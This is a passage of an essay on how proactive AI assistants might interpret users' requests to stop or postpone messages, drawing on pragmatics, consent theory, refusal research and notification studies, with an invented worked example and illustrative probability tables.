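# Interpreting requests to stop AI messages: what they cover and how long they last

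## What is unclear when someone tells an assistant to stop messaging?

A *stop request* is anything a person says in ordinary language to make an AI assistant stop or postpone its messages, such as "stop messaging me" or "not now." People seldom say which messages should stop or when they may start again. This rarely matters between friends, who can usually guess. But an assistant may send several kinds of messages through several channels, and "stop messaging me" could apply to one of them or to all.

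For years this question hardly came up, because chatbots only replied to messages and anyone who had had enough could close the window. It began to come up more when companies started selling assistants that message users first.

### Assistants that write first

An *unprompted message* is one that an assistant sends when the user has not just written to it. OpenAI took an early step towards such messages in September 2025 with Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that researched topics overnight and put a set of cards on the user's phone each day. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) opens with the line "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation". Pulse sent only one batch a day, in one app, so a user who tired of it had a single stream of messages to object to. Each card expired at the end of the day unless the user saved it or asked about it.

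OpenAI took its next, much larger step on 29 September 2026, when it introduced dots, always-on agents that take on ongoing work and continue it between conversations. Scribner (2026) called them the company's biggest consumer bet in *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*. A dot can read the email, calendar and other apps that its user connects, and it can message the user when something there seems to matter. In *OpenAI DevDay 2026*, Shivam (2026) described a launch demonstration in which a dot detected from the calendar that its user was working through dinner and suggested food deliveries, with prices.

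Users gained more ways to exchange messages with a dot over the autumn. At first they could reach one only through ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Dots Can Now Be Used Via iMessage And RCS* (2026). On 28 October OpenAI began testing texting for Pro subscribers in the United States, over iMessage on iPhones and RCS, a newer standard for text messages, on Android phones. The dot "will also text you proactively", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026) reports that by 19 November, when OpenAI started testing dots on its $20-a-month Plus plan, iPhone users could also answer a dot directly from a notification, which gave them another place to type "not now".

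On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and opened them to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. OpenAI said that people could reach a dot through ChatGPT, Slack, voice calls and Apple's CarPlay, and that each dot would soon have its own email address. Texting remained limited to eligible Pro users, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. So most people with a dot get its messages in ChatGPT or Slack, and a smaller group can also get its texts.

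Rival products work similarly. Meta opened its agent, Muse, to the US public on 8 September 2026, through its own app and WhatsApp, according to the Japanese news site Mynavi News' *Anthropic、能動型AIエージェント「Claude Duet」発表 Meta「Muse」と競合* (2026). Anthropic followed on 21 October with Claude Duet, which Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) call an app where its Claude model "works as a proactive agent". The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent* explained that Duet sends a morning briefing, checks the user's accounts every few hours and writes again if it finds something that needs attention. CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* reported that Anthropic concedes Duet can misjudge urgency. An agent that misjudges urgency will sooner or later interrupt someone who then tells it to stop.

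### Channel, subject, kind and duration

The *scope* of a stop request is the set of messages it covers, as determined by channel, subject and kind of message. Its *duration* is how long it lasts and what ends it.

A *channel* is a route by which messages arrive, such as app notifications, text, email or Slack. With older automated texts, it was usually clear which channel a request to stop covered. In the appointment software that Kaizenovate supports, for example, a patient who replies STOP to a text blocks all texts at the phone carrier level, while app notifications and emails have their own controls. A dot, however, shares one memory across the text thread and the ChatGPT app, so a complaint typed in the thread could also apply to messages in the app. It may be unclear whether the user intended this, because she could be tired of her phone buzzing or of the assistant itself.

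A request to stop may not make clear how broad a subject it covers. OpenAI's examples of what a dot might do include noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill, and looking out for apartments within a budget. Someone who says "stop" after the television message may want no more messages about that television, about bargains, or about anything to do with money. A subject can also span several product features. For example, an assistant might have a feature called shopping tips and also mention a price cut in its morning summary, so switching off the feature would not stop every mention of price cuts.

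The kind of message depends on who started what. A *suggestion* is an unprompted message that the assistant sends on its own initiative, like the dinner offers at the launch. A *requested alert* is an unprompted message that the user asked for in advance, such as a reminder. A *reply* answers something the user has just written. These three are easy to tell apart in clean cases, and a fair number of real messages are not clean:

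- A user who asks for news of apartments has requested the watch, but the assistant picks the moment and decides which apartments count.
- Engadget's *OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent* (2026) described a dot's texts as updates about tasks the user had assigned. OpenAI's release notes speak of updates that "may be relevant for you", which lets in a good deal more.
- In the television example the dot starts a refund request only once the user approves, so it has to write and ask. If the user has silenced it, the refund waits.
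- Agents that companies run in Slack can answer later messages in a thread without anyone mentioning them again, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* (2026). To the agent's creator that may look like a reply. To a colleague who was talking to someone else, it probably looks like an interruption.

People most often leave out how long the assistant should stop. "Stop messaging me" sets no end, while "not now" implies one without specifying it. The end could be a clock time, an event (the meeting finishes, the child falls asleep) or the user getting back in touch. Software can fill the gap with a *cooldown*, a set waiting time before the system may contact the user again, though a fixed number of hours may have little to do with what the user had in mind. Some people who say "stop" are objecting to the frequency of messages and would be content with fewer, so no period of silence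 is quite what they want.

These four things vary independently, as the settings of existing products show fairly clearly. ChatGPT has a notification category called "Recommendations". The tutorial site Guideflow's *How to disable push notifications for recommendations in ChatGPT* leads to one switch for that category, and its *How to disable email notifications for recommendations in ChatGPT* leads to another, so a user can turn off these messages on one channel and keep them on the other. Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* reported that Duet's users will be able to set how often it writes and on which topics, which separates frequency from subject. Sometimes two of the four are linked. Duet also keeps separate conversations for separate topics, according to ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026), so a "stop" typed in the one about invoices is quite likely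 about invoices, whereas a single text thread for everything gives no such hint about the subject.

### Mara at 9:40 pm

The following example is invented, and the later sections return to it. Mara has an assistant that reaches her through its app, by text and in Slack. It resembles the products above without being any one of them. It sends her three things:

- a morning briefing at 7 am, in the app and in Slack, which came with the assistant and which she has never asked for or turned off;
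- shopping tips, by text or in the app, at no fixed time;
- medicine reminders, by text, at 8 am and 10 pm, which she set up herself.

At 9:40 one evening, the assistant texts Mara that headphones she had looked at have dropped in price. She replies, "stop messaging me". She could plausibly mean any of the six things below, each listed with what the assistant would still send.

| What "stop messaging me" may mean | 10 pm medicine reminder | 7 am briefing | Later shopping tips |
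|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the headphones | Sent | Sent | Sent, about other things |
| No more shopping tips | Sent | Sent | None |
| No more texts | Not by text | Sent | In the app only |
| Nothing I didn't ask for | Sent | Not sent | None |
| Nothing more tonight | Not sent | Sent | Sent, from tomorrow |
| No unprompted messages again | Not sent | Not sent | None |

Only the last row matches the broadest meaning of Mara's words, and even there the assistant still answers when she writes to it. A stricter reading could also rule out the reply "OK, I'll stop," because that is a message too.

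In the second version Mara's reply to the same text is "not now".

| What "not now" may mean | 10 pm medicine reminder | 7 am briefing | The headphones and later tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm busy, tell me in a bit | Sent | Sent | The headphones again later this evening, other tips as usual |
| No shopping tonight | Sent | Sent | Both from tomorrow |
| Leave me alone tonight | Not sent | Sent | Both from tomorrow |
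| No texts this late, on any night | Not by text | Sent | Both, with texts in the daytime only |
| No thanks (a polite refusal) | Sent | Sent | Never the headphones, other tips as usual |
| I have too much on, so only what I asked for until I'm through it | Sent | Not sent | Neither until she gives some sign |

"Not now" is the milder reply on most of these readings. But the fourth row is a standing rule that affects every night's 10 pm reminder, and the fifth rules out ever mentioning the headphones again. If the sale ends at midnight, waiting until tomorrow also has the same effect for Mara as never mentioning them again.

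The tables leave out many combinations. Suppose Mara's reply could cover texts alone or all channels; the headphones, shopping or everything; suggestions, all unprompted messages, or replies as well; and either tonight or the time until she says otherwise. That gives 36 readings (2 × 3 × 3 × 2). Some would stop exactly the same messages in practice, because Mara has set up no alerts about shopping. Others differ in one important way. Of "no unprompted messages tonight" and "no suggestions tonight", only the first would stop messages about her medicine.

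It is unclear whether Mara wants the briefing to stop. She never requested it, so it counts as a suggestion by the definition above, but she may have read it every morning for months and may think of it as hers. An assistant that sorts messages only by whether the user set them up would cancel the briefing under the fourth row of the first table, and Mara might well be surprised when it doesn't arrive at 7 am. She also didn't mention the price watch. Telling an assistant to stop messaging is different from telling it to stop working, and neither reply makes clear whether it should keep checking the price of the headphones without telling her.

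An assistant can misread Mara's request in two ways. *Reading too narrowly* means continuing to send messages that she meant to stop, for example texting her about a toaster ten minutes later because she had complained only about headphones. *Reading too broadly* means withholding messages that she still wanted, most likely the medicine reminder. One interpretation can make both mistakes. If Mara meant "no more shopping tips" and the assistant takes it as "no more texts", she loses her reminders and still gets tips in the app. One mistake can also do much more harm than the other.

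The assistant could ask Mara a *clarifying question*, one meant to find out which of several readings the user had in mind. But that would mean sending another text to someone who has just asked for none, and she may not answer it. Meanwhile, the assistant needs a *provisional reading*, the interpretation it acts on until the user says otherwise. It has twenty minutes to choose one, because at 10 pm it must either send the medicine reminder or hold it back.

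## Which messages does "stop messaging me" cover?

Listeners routinely supply what a sentence leaves out. In *Language in Context*, Stanley (2007) notes that "Jack is tall" may mean that Jack is tall for a fourth-grade student, although neither "Jack" nor "tall" refers to school. Mara's assistant has to fill a similar gap in her reply, "stop messaging me". Philosophers and linguists explain how people do this in several ways, and their explanations favour different readings of the reply.

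### How listeners fill the gap

Someone who looks around a kitchen after a party and says "every bottle is empty" means the bottles in the room, or the ones she bought for the party, not every bottle in the universe. Philosophers call this *domain restriction*. A word such as "every" applies to a limited set of things, and the speaker leaves the limit unspoken. "On Quantifier Domain Restriction", a 2000 paper by Jason Stanley and Zoltán Gendler Szabó, discusses the bottle sentence and argues that the limit is part of what the sentence itself expresses. It rejects the view that the listener first hears a claim about all bottles and then works out that the speaker must have meant less. On either view, the listener has to find the right limit. Mara's sentence contains no "every", but it amounts to "send me no messages", and the assistant has to work out which messages she meant.

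Listeners limit what a phrase covers much more easily in some ways than in others. Ritchie and Schiller (2024), in *Default Domain Restriction Possibilities*, imagine a room with three books on a table and several stacks of books on the floor. Listeners can't take "every book is on the table" to mean every hardcover book, even if the three on the table are the only hardcovers in the room. People can limit what they hear to the present place and time without any preparation, but they need some to limit it by color, kind or history. In another example, two department store employees are assembling a display of blue merchandise. One asks where the blue things are, and the other answers that the shirts are near the register and the book is on the table. Now "the book" can mean the blue book, even if two other books are beside it.

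These defaults favor "no more texts", since the text thread is probably the nearest thing to a place in Mara's case. If time matters more to her than place, they favor "nothing more tonight". "No more shopping tips" limits by subject, so it needs preparation. The headphones text provided some by bringing up shopping just before, but Mara and her assistant had no joint plan involving headphones, unlike the two employees, who shared a task. The argument for "no more texts" is not strong either, because a text thread is a place only by analogy.

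Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) gave the classic account of *implied meaning*, what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of her words. Grice assumed that people in conversation normally cooperate by saying as much as the exchange requires and no more, saying what they believe and have evidence for, staying relevant, and being clear and brief. When a remark seems to break one of these rules, the listener looks for something the speaker could have meant that would make it cooperative. If a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner, the driver can infer that the garage may well be open, because otherwise the answer wouldn't help him.

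The rule about saying enough gives the assistant a reason to read Mara's message broadly. If she had wanted only the shopping tips to stop, she could have written "stop sending me deals", which is hardly longer. But the rule requires only as much detail as the exchange needs. If Mara thought she was obviously complaining about shopping, she didn't need to name the subject, and the rule fits the narrow reading just as well. The right reading depends on how obvious the subject was to both of them, which Grice's rules don't settle.

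Grice made three other points that weaken any inference from what Mara left out. Speakers can opt out of cooperating, for example by saying that their lips are sealed, and "stop messaging me" looks a lot like opting out. Someone ending a conversation has little reason to choose her words for the other party's convenience. Grice also held that listeners work out implied meanings from facts that both sides know or assume they share. The assistant has a list of the three kinds of messages it sends, but Mara may not have that list in mind at 9:40 pm, and she may not think of a medicine reminder as the assistant "messaging" her at all. Finally, Grice accepted that several explanations of a remark can fit equally well, which makes the implied meaning indefinite. It's quite possible that Mara hasn't decided anything about the 7 am briefing.

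A third account comes from Roberts (2012), who in *Information structure in discourse* treats a conversation as an attempt to answer a series of questions, many of them unspoken. A remark is relevant only if it addresses the *question under discussion*. One question can contain another, so a full answer to "What do you like?" also answers "What food do you like?" The headphones text raised something like "Do you want to hear about these headphones?" That question is part of a larger one, "Which bargains do you want to hear about?", which is itself part of "Which messages do you want from me?" "No thanks" would have answered the first question, so Mara was probably addressing one of the larger ones. The question about bargains is closer to what the assistant had just said, which favors reading her message as "no more shopping tips".

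On Roberts's account, a question guides a conversation once the people talking have accepted it, but Mara never accepted a question about headphones. The assistant raised the subject unprompted. Unprompted messages are therefore weaker evidence of what a user is talking about than a question she asked.

Roberts left commands out of that paper and returned to them in *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics* (2023). On this later account, listeners interpret a command in light of the goals and plans that people have made evident. Context can even determine whether the words are a command. "Pay your rent by Monday" is normally an order, but as an answer to "What are Mrs. Johnson's demands?" it only reports what she demands. When Mara set a reminder for 10 pm, she made it evident that she wants to take her medicine then. If "stop messaging me" cancels the reminder, she must have dropped that goal,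 or stopped needing help with it, while reading a text about headphones. She may have, but the assistant would need better evidence than those three words. Of the three accounts, this one gives the best argument for keeping the reminder.

### What fixes the scope of a permission, or of its withdrawal

Mara's intention may not determine which messages her request covers. She allowed the assistant to message her when she started using it, and "stop messaging me" takes back some or all of that permission. Philosophers disagree about whether the scope of a permission depends on the speaker's intention, the words as people would ordinarily understand them, or the evidence available to the hearer.

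Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, argues that what consent covers depends on the evidence of what the person giving it intended. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, explains the rival views by imagining letting a friend stay in a summer house and asking whether the friend may bring a dog. On one view, that depends only on whether Woodard intended to allow it. This fits the claim by Alexander, Hurd and Westen, in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, that consent is an attitude a person can have without telling anyone. On another view, the friend must also have understood the intention correctly.

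Dougherty rejects both, partly because of cases in which the speaker is mistaken. In Woodard's version, the owner says "Please, bring your dog!" because she thinks the friend has a golden retriever, but the dog is a Labrador. Intuitively, she has allowed the Labrador, even if she privately wanted no Labradors in the house. The public meaning of her words outweighs her private intention here, but Dougherty doesn't think ordinary meaning settles every case. Conventions are one kind of evidence, alongside earlier exchanges and what the friend knows about the owner, and no kind automatically takes priority.

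Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, quotes the resulting Due Diligence Principle in full. In plainer words, a permission covers an action at a given time if and only if:

1. the person is giving permission, or has given it and not taken it back;
2. the available evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that she intends it to cover that action;
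3. the evidence would still support this after the other party had made the inquiries it ought to make.

How much evidence is sufficient depends partly on what a misunderstanding would cost.

These views give different answers if Mara sends "stop messaging me" while thinking only about shopping. Her request covers only the shopping tips if we go by her intention, and all messages if we go by the ordinary meaning of her words. If we go by the evidence, what it covers depends on what the assistant knows about her and what it would learn by checking.

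An account of permission may not also work for refusal. Dougherty's principle mentions withdrawal only in its first clause and treats it as all or nothing, but Mara may have taken back only part of a permission. One could extend the principle so that she has withdrawn permission for a message only if the evidence sufficiently supports that she meant to withdraw it. Or one could apply the original test again after her reply, and allow a message only if the evidence still sufficiently supports that she permits it. These extensions give opposite results when the evidence is mixed. If the evidence about the 7 am briefing is evenly balanced, the assistant may send it under the first extension but not under the second.

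The second extension is closer to the purpose of consent. Requiring consent protects a homeowner or a surgeon's patient, so if there is doubt about consent, the other party should not go ahead. This reasoning works well for suggestions, since the assistant does Mara no wrong by failing to mention a bargain, but it is a poor fit for alerts she requested. A surgeon who doesn't operate usually leaves the patient as she was, while an assistant that withholds the 10 pm reminder stops something Mara asked for and may be relying on.

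Dougherty says people can consent either by giving permission or by asking someone to do something, such as walk a dog. Ichikawa argues that the two are less alike than Dougherty supposes, because a person can permit something without wanting anyone to do it. Mara permitted the briefing but asked for the reminders. If she may no longer permit a message, the assistant has good reason to hold it back. The possibility that she has cancelled an instruction is a much weaker reason to stop following it.

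Refusals also differ in strength. A host who yawns and says "well, it's getting late" would like her guests to leave, but Ichikawa doubts that guests who linger are trespassing. The host has expressed a preference without withdrawing her permission for them to be there. Someone who says "stop messaging me" plainly withdraws a permission, while "not now" is perhaps closer to the host's hint. Dougherty and Ichikawa agree that a withdrawal takes effect even if the other party fails to understand it, so Mara's refusal holds even if the assistant misreads it.

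Ichikawa mainly objects that evidence determines when someone has a duty to check, not what the other person consented to. In his example, you ask to use his back yard to meet some friends, and he says yes, but a passing train drowns out his answer. On Dougherty's principle, he hasn't consented, because your evidence is insufficient. Ichikawa thinks he has consented, and that you have a separate duty to make sure before your friends arrive. He also finds it strange that, on Dougherty's principle, a doctor could create a patient's consent just by learning more about how the patient talks.

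Ichikawa's view seems better for an assistant, because it separates what Mara refused from what the assistant may do while it doesn't know what she refused. If she writes the next morning that she did want the reminder, she is reporting what she meant all along, and the assistant may have been wrong about that without being careless. Dougherty's principle is still useful for deciding what to do before she clarifies, when the assistant has only the evidence and the stakes to go on. Woodard complains that the principle is too demanding, because people would have to weigh conventions, context, history and personality before they acted. Software with a log of every exchange could do part of this more easily than a house guest can, although it can't tell from the log how much evidence is enough.

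### Cues to scope

The message a user replies to is usually a clue to the subject and kind of message she wants stopped. Mara was replying to a shopping tip, so the first guess is that she wants no more messages about shopping. This clue is strongest when the assistant has sent nothing else for hours and the reply comes within seconds. It misleads when the user is objecting to a series of messages. If the assistant had sent five messages on five subjects since dinner, Mara may have been complaining about all five, even though she replied to the one about headphones. The clue also misleads when the user is reacting to her situation. Someone whose phone buzzes in the middle of an argument might say "stop messaging me" to any message.

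Mara's reply by text is weak evidence that she meant texts in particular. People usually reply where a message arrived, so she may have replied by text only because the message was in front of her. iPhone owners can answer an OpenAI dot from the notification itself, and some may not notice which channel they are using. The evidence is stronger when the user names the channel, as in "stop texting me". If Mara had opened the app to complain about a text, she would have gone out of her way to do it, and she would more likely be objecting to the assistant in general.

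Particular words can widen or narrow the request. "All" suggests a broad reading and more or less rules out the narrow one, "drop the headphones". But listeners limit "all" by context, as they do "every", so "stop all messages" in a thread of only shopping tips may cover all the tips but not messages on Slack. Grice observed that a speaker can cancel an implied meaning by adding a clause, and "stop messaging me, and I mean everything" would cancel the implied limit to shopping.

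"These" suggests the opposite. Roberts holds that demonstratives such as "these" refer to something already familiar to both parties, even if no one has mentioned it. "Stop these" therefore refers to messages that Mara and the assistant can both identify, and the plural means it covers more than the one about headphones. The word misleads when the screen shows different kinds of messages. Mara's medicine reminders also arrive by text, so if that morning's reminder is visible just above the headphones message, "these" could include it.

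Earlier complaints suggest that the user wants more kinds of messages to stop than the assistant assumed last time. If Mara replied "not interested" to a text about a kettle on Monday and one about a lamp on Wednesday, then complains about a text on headphones on Friday, the assistant has little reason to conclude that she dislikes only those headphones. This inference is unreliable if the assistant ignored or misread her earlier replies, because she may be repeating Monday's request more crossly. It is also unreliable if the earlier complaints had another cause, such as a message that arrived at 3 am.

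Roberts' account of commands and Dougherty's distinction both support keeping an alert that the user set up herself. But people forget what they have set up, and a medicine reminder may continue weeks after the course has ended. A requested alert can also be the nuisance if it repeats every five minutes until the user responds. And a message can be wanted even if the user never requested it, because people come to depend on such messages, as Mara may have with her briefing.

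### Mara's reply, with one fact changed at a time

The cues conflict, so the assistant needs a way to combine them. Ritchie and Schiller describe one approach, Rational Speech Act theory, which models speakers and listeners as reasoning about each other with Bayes' rule. In a simplified version, the listener starts with how likely each meaning was before she heard the words. She multiplies that by how likely a speaker who meant it would be to choose those words, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

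The figures below are invented to illustrate the method. Shopping tips start highest because Mara was answering one. "No more texts" starts low because the channel is a weak cue, and "no unprompted messages" starts low because it would cancel reminders she set up. The table leaves out "nothing more tonight" because it concerns duration.

| What Mara may mean | Likelihood before her reply | Chance that she would then say "stop messaging me" | Product | Likelihood after her reply |
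|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the headphones | 20% | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| No more shopping tips | 40% | 20% | 8% | 27% |
| No more texts | 10% | 30% | 3% | 10% |
| Nothing I didn't ask for | 20% | 50% | 10% | 33% |
| No unprompted messages | 10% | 80% | 8% | 27% |

The products add up to 30%, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The most likely reading gets only 33%, so an assistant that applied it to every message would probably have misread her. The assistant can instead consider each message separately and add up the probabilities of the readings that would stop it. Every reading except the first would stop another shopping text, so there is a 97% chance that her request covers one. Only "no more texts" and "no unprompted messages" would stop the 10 pm reminder from arriving by text, so the chance that her request covers that reminder text is 37%.

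Now suppose this is Mara's third complaint of the week, after the kettle and the lamp. The reading "drop the headphones" is no longer credible, so the assistant might reassign that reading's 20 points, giving five each to "no more shopping tips" and "no unprompted messages" and ten to "nothing I didn't ask for".

Suppose instead that this is her first complaint and she writes "stop these". The starting figures are the same as in the table, but the chances that she would choose those words change to, say, 10%, 60%, 20%, 20% and 5%, from the top row down. The results for each message follow.

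| Chance that Mara wants this message stopped | "Stop messaging me" | The same words, third complaint this week | "Stop these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next shopping tip, by text | 97% | 100% | 94% |
| Next shopping tip, in the app | 87% | 92% | 88% |
| 7 am briefing | 60% | 69% | 14% |
| 10 pm medicine reminder, by text | 37% | 38% | 8% |

The third complaint makes it more likely that Mara wants the briefing stopped, but barely changes how likely she is to want the medicine reminder stopped. This seems right, because all three complaints were about suggestions and she has never objected to a reminder. The wording "stop these" has a much larger effect than the third complaint. With that wording, the shopping tips should still stop, but the assistant can be fairly confident that she wants to keep both the briefing and the reminder.

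Some of these results depend heavily on the invented figures. If "no unprompted messages" starts at 20% and "no more shopping tips" at 30%, the chance that Mara doesn't want the medicine reminder rises from 37% to 53%, while the chance that she doesn't want the next shopping text stays at 97%. So the assistant can safely conclude that it should stop the shopping texts, but it should be much less sure about the medicine reminder.

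Better starting figures would have to come from observation. Ritchie and Schiller describe an experiment in which participants guessed which object a speaker meant by a word they believed came from a foreign language. Their guesses therefore reflected what stood out rather than the word's meaning. A company could do something similar for its assistant by recording which messages users turned back on after a stop request. That record would miss users who never noticed that a message had stopped.

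The message Mara is answering can matter more than any of this. Suppose she sends the same three words at 10:01 pm, in reply to the medicine reminder. It now matters much less that she set up the reminder herself, because she is replying to it. She may have already taken the medicine, finished the course, or become tired of the assistant. The table has no row for the first two possibilities.

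## How long does the request last, and what ends it?

An assistant that knew exactly which messages Mara wanted to stop would still have to work out when it may send them again. "Stop messaging me" and "not now" leave the timing unclear in different ways.

### What the words leave open

Someone who says "stop" assumes that something has been going on and demands that it end, but the word leaves open whether it may start again. A man can stop smoking in May and start again in June. Mara could naturally add either "for an hour" or "for good" to her message.

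Listeners usually infer how long a request lasts from the speaker's reason for making it. Someone who says "stop talking" in a cinema wants quiet until the film ends, while someone who tells a salesman "stop calling me" wants no more calls at all. This fits Roberts's account, which ties commands to the goals people have made evident. Each request plausibly lasts as long as the goal behind it. But Mara hasn't made her goal evident. She may want quiet until the end of a film that the headphones text interrupted, or she may be sick of the assistant and never want another message.

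An assistant that doesn't know the reason for the request can't tell when that reason no longer applies. So it should treat "stop" as lasting until something ends it, but not as permanent. Mara can end it at any time by telling the assistant to start again.

"Not now" literally rules out only the present, but it suggests that later might be fine. Grice's rule about saying enough explains why. If Mara never wanted to hear about the headphones, she could have written the shorter "no", so she seems to have added "now" for a purpose. She could cancel the suggestion by writing "not now, and not later either".

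How long "now" lasts is also unclear. It lasts about a minute for someone carrying shopping up the stairs, and could last half a year for someone with a newborn. So even a listener who is sure that Mara is only postponing the headphones can't tell for how long.

A bigger weakness in inferring "later is fine" from "not now" is that she may have had another reason to add "now", such as politeness.

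### Postponing as a way of refusing

People seldom refuse with a plain "no". *Just Say No?* (Kitzinger and Frith, 1999) reviews conversation analysis research based on detailed transcripts of recorded everyday talk. Speakers tended to accept invitations immediately and plainly. When they refused, they typically paused, began with "well", said something nice and gave an excuse. One person who was invited over for coffee called the invitation sweet, doubted being able to make it "this morning", and explained that an advertisement in the paper meant staying near the phone. These words rule out only one morning, but the time limit also helps to soften the refusal. Kitzinger and Frith list "not today, but tomorrow" among the ways of doing so.

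Kitzinger and Frith's own evidence comes from focus groups in which 58 female school and university students talked about refusing sex. The students very often recommended some form of "not yet" or "maybe sometime in the future". One described it as saying "no" in the sense of "not now" rather than never. They thought this more acceptable than a bare refusal, but also discussed the trouble it could cause later. Kitzinger and Frith argue that listeners understand such answers perfectly well, and that men who claim not to are pretending not to know how everybody refuses things.

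These findings are limited partly because the students described how they refuse, and nobody recorded them doing it. Kitzinger and Frith knew of no research that used recordings of real sexual refusals, so they rely on recordings of other kinds of invitations and requests to show how listeners respond. Those recordings show that listeners reacted as if to a refusal, but they don't prove what the speakers intended. The sample was also narrow. *Reputations, relationships and refusing sex* (1999), which appears to draw on the same groups, describes the 58 participants as white, heterosexual volunteers.

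Linguists have also studied written refusals, which are closer to Mara's case. In 1990, Beebe, Takahashi and Uliss-Weltz published a widely used classification of refusals. They gave people written dialogues and asked them to fill in the missing refusal. *Pragmatic transfer and proficiency in refusals of Korean EFL learners* reused their test, in which participants turn down requests, invitations, offers and suggestions from people of higher, equal and lower status. In the original study, Americans typically started with a positive remark such as "I would like to", then expressed regret, then gave an excuse. Japanese participants apologized more often to people of higher status than to people of lower status. *Interlanguage refusals and the initiating acts* (Chen and Yang, 2007) applied the 1990 classification to 12 such dialogues completed by 40 learners of English and 40 Americans.

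People filling in a questionnaire write what they believe they would say, with time to compose it and nobody to offend. More importantly for Mara, all these participants were refusing other people, or imagining that they were. Software has no feelings to hurt and no authority over her, so she has less reason to disguise a no. She also wrote only two words, without the usual thanks, regret or excuse, so a literal postponement is somewhat more likely than the research on refusals suggests.

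But many apps have trained people to refuse this way, by offering a button marked "Not now" where one would expect "No", and people carry that habit into other settings. I wouldn't put much weight on the literal meaning here. The message Mara is answering is probably a better guide. If she replies "not now" to a medicine reminder she set up, she is almost certainly postponing it, because the reminder isn't an offer she might politely decline. The headphones text was an offer, so she may well be refusing it.

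Anyone who gains from interpreting "not now" as "later" should be especially careful. Kitzinger and Frith quote a 1994 guide that warned women against saying "Not now, can't we wait?" because a man could think they needed more urging. They reply that the problem is men who don't like the refusal, rather than women who phrase it badly. A text about headphones is trivial by comparison, but a company that profits when Mara buys things also has a motive to interpret "not now" as "ask me again". At most, she has said that she may not mind another mention, but she hasn't asked for one.

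### How long people postpone things

If Mara does mean "later", phone notifications offer some evidence of how much later. People can *snooze* a notification, which dismisses it until a time they choose. For *Snooze! Investigating the User-Defined Deferral of Mobile Notifications* (2018), Weber, Voit and colleagues released a free Android app that added this function and studied 295 people who used it for at least two days during 2017 and early 2018. The app randomly assigned each user one of two menus, though users could switch. One listed lengths of time from five minutes to three days, and the other listed moments such as the next full hour, this evening or next week. Both also let users enter their own time.

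The researchers excluded each user's first day, when people were probably just trying the button. The remaining data covered 1,191 notifications snoozed by 129 users. Most delays were short. On the menu of lengths, five minutes was the most popular choice at 29%, followed by one hour at 17% and half an hour at 15%. On the menu of specific times, 24% chose the next full hour and 12% chose this evening. About 79% of the notifications came back the day they arrived, 17% came back the next day, and 4% took longer. Delays were several hours longer in the evening, when people tended to snooze notifications until the morning.

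One person accounted for 402 of the 1,191 notifications, so that user's habits could have shaped the totals. In a second study, the researchers asked 16 people to use the app for a week. Fifteen of them snoozed a total of 109 notifications, and no one snoozed more than 25. Again, about 80% came back the same day, 16% the next day and 5% later. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on one user, though most participants in the second study had technical backgrounds.

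The more serious limit is that people snooze what they want to see again, as Weber and colleagues also assume. People could swipe away notifications they didn't care about, and the figures leave out everything they swiped away. The figures therefore suggest that if "not now" is a real postponement, it probably means hours and rarely more than a day or two. The assistant also needs to know whether it is a real postponement, which the figures can't show. The subjects people chose give a small hint. Only 26 of the 1,191 snoozed notifications came from shopping or finance apps, against 251 from messaging apps and 430 from calendars and reminders. These numbers are consistent with few people wanting a missed bargain to come back, though people may just have received few shopping notifications.

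The interviews after the second study show why a single cooldown would suit people badly. Some participants liked choosing a length of time because they could estimate when they'd be free. Others thought in parts of the day, such as the lunch break or after work, and found converting these into hours a nuisance. One man had to ask his wife before he could accept an invitation, so his timing depended on when he could talk to her. Participants also suggested having notifications return when they reached a particular place.

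Researchers who design health apps have had to choose in advance how long a pause lasts. HeartSteps is an app that encourages inactive adults to walk by sending suggestions to their phones. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) describes a six-week trial with 44 adults. Seewald, Smith and colleagues (2018) report in *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* that 37 people completed it. Five times a day, the app had a 60% chance of sending a suggestion. Participants could give the suggestion a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or turn suggestions off for a while.

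Published accounts disagree about how long participants could switch off suggestions. *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (2015), which set out the design, lists 4, 8 or 12 hours. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) lists 1, 2, 4 or 8 hours, and Seewald and colleagues give a maximum of 12. In all three accounts, suggestions could resume within half a day without the participant doing anything. The researchers chose lengths they considered reasonable, but participants may have wanted different ones.

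The researchers classed participants who switched off the suggestions as "unavailable", the same label they gave to people who were driving or already walking. *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (2025) shows that later versions of the app treated do-not-disturb times the same way. The trial therefore took switching off to be a fact about the person's circumstances, and used the thumbs-down button to record opinions about the suggestions. That makes sense for people who had volunteered for a study about becoming more active. The 2015 design paper calls the option to switch off critical to keeping participants engaged, presumably because people who can get a few quiet hours are less likely to give up on the app.

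Mara never volunteered for shopping tips, so the assistant has less reason to assume that her circumstances are the problem. Resuming the messages automatically also makes sense only if they are still worth having. By day 29 of the 42-day trial, the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the walking suggestions on how much people walked.

### When someone keeps postponing

A person who says "not now" once may be busy, but repeated deferrals begin to look like a refusal, and phones and browsers already have rules that treat them that way.

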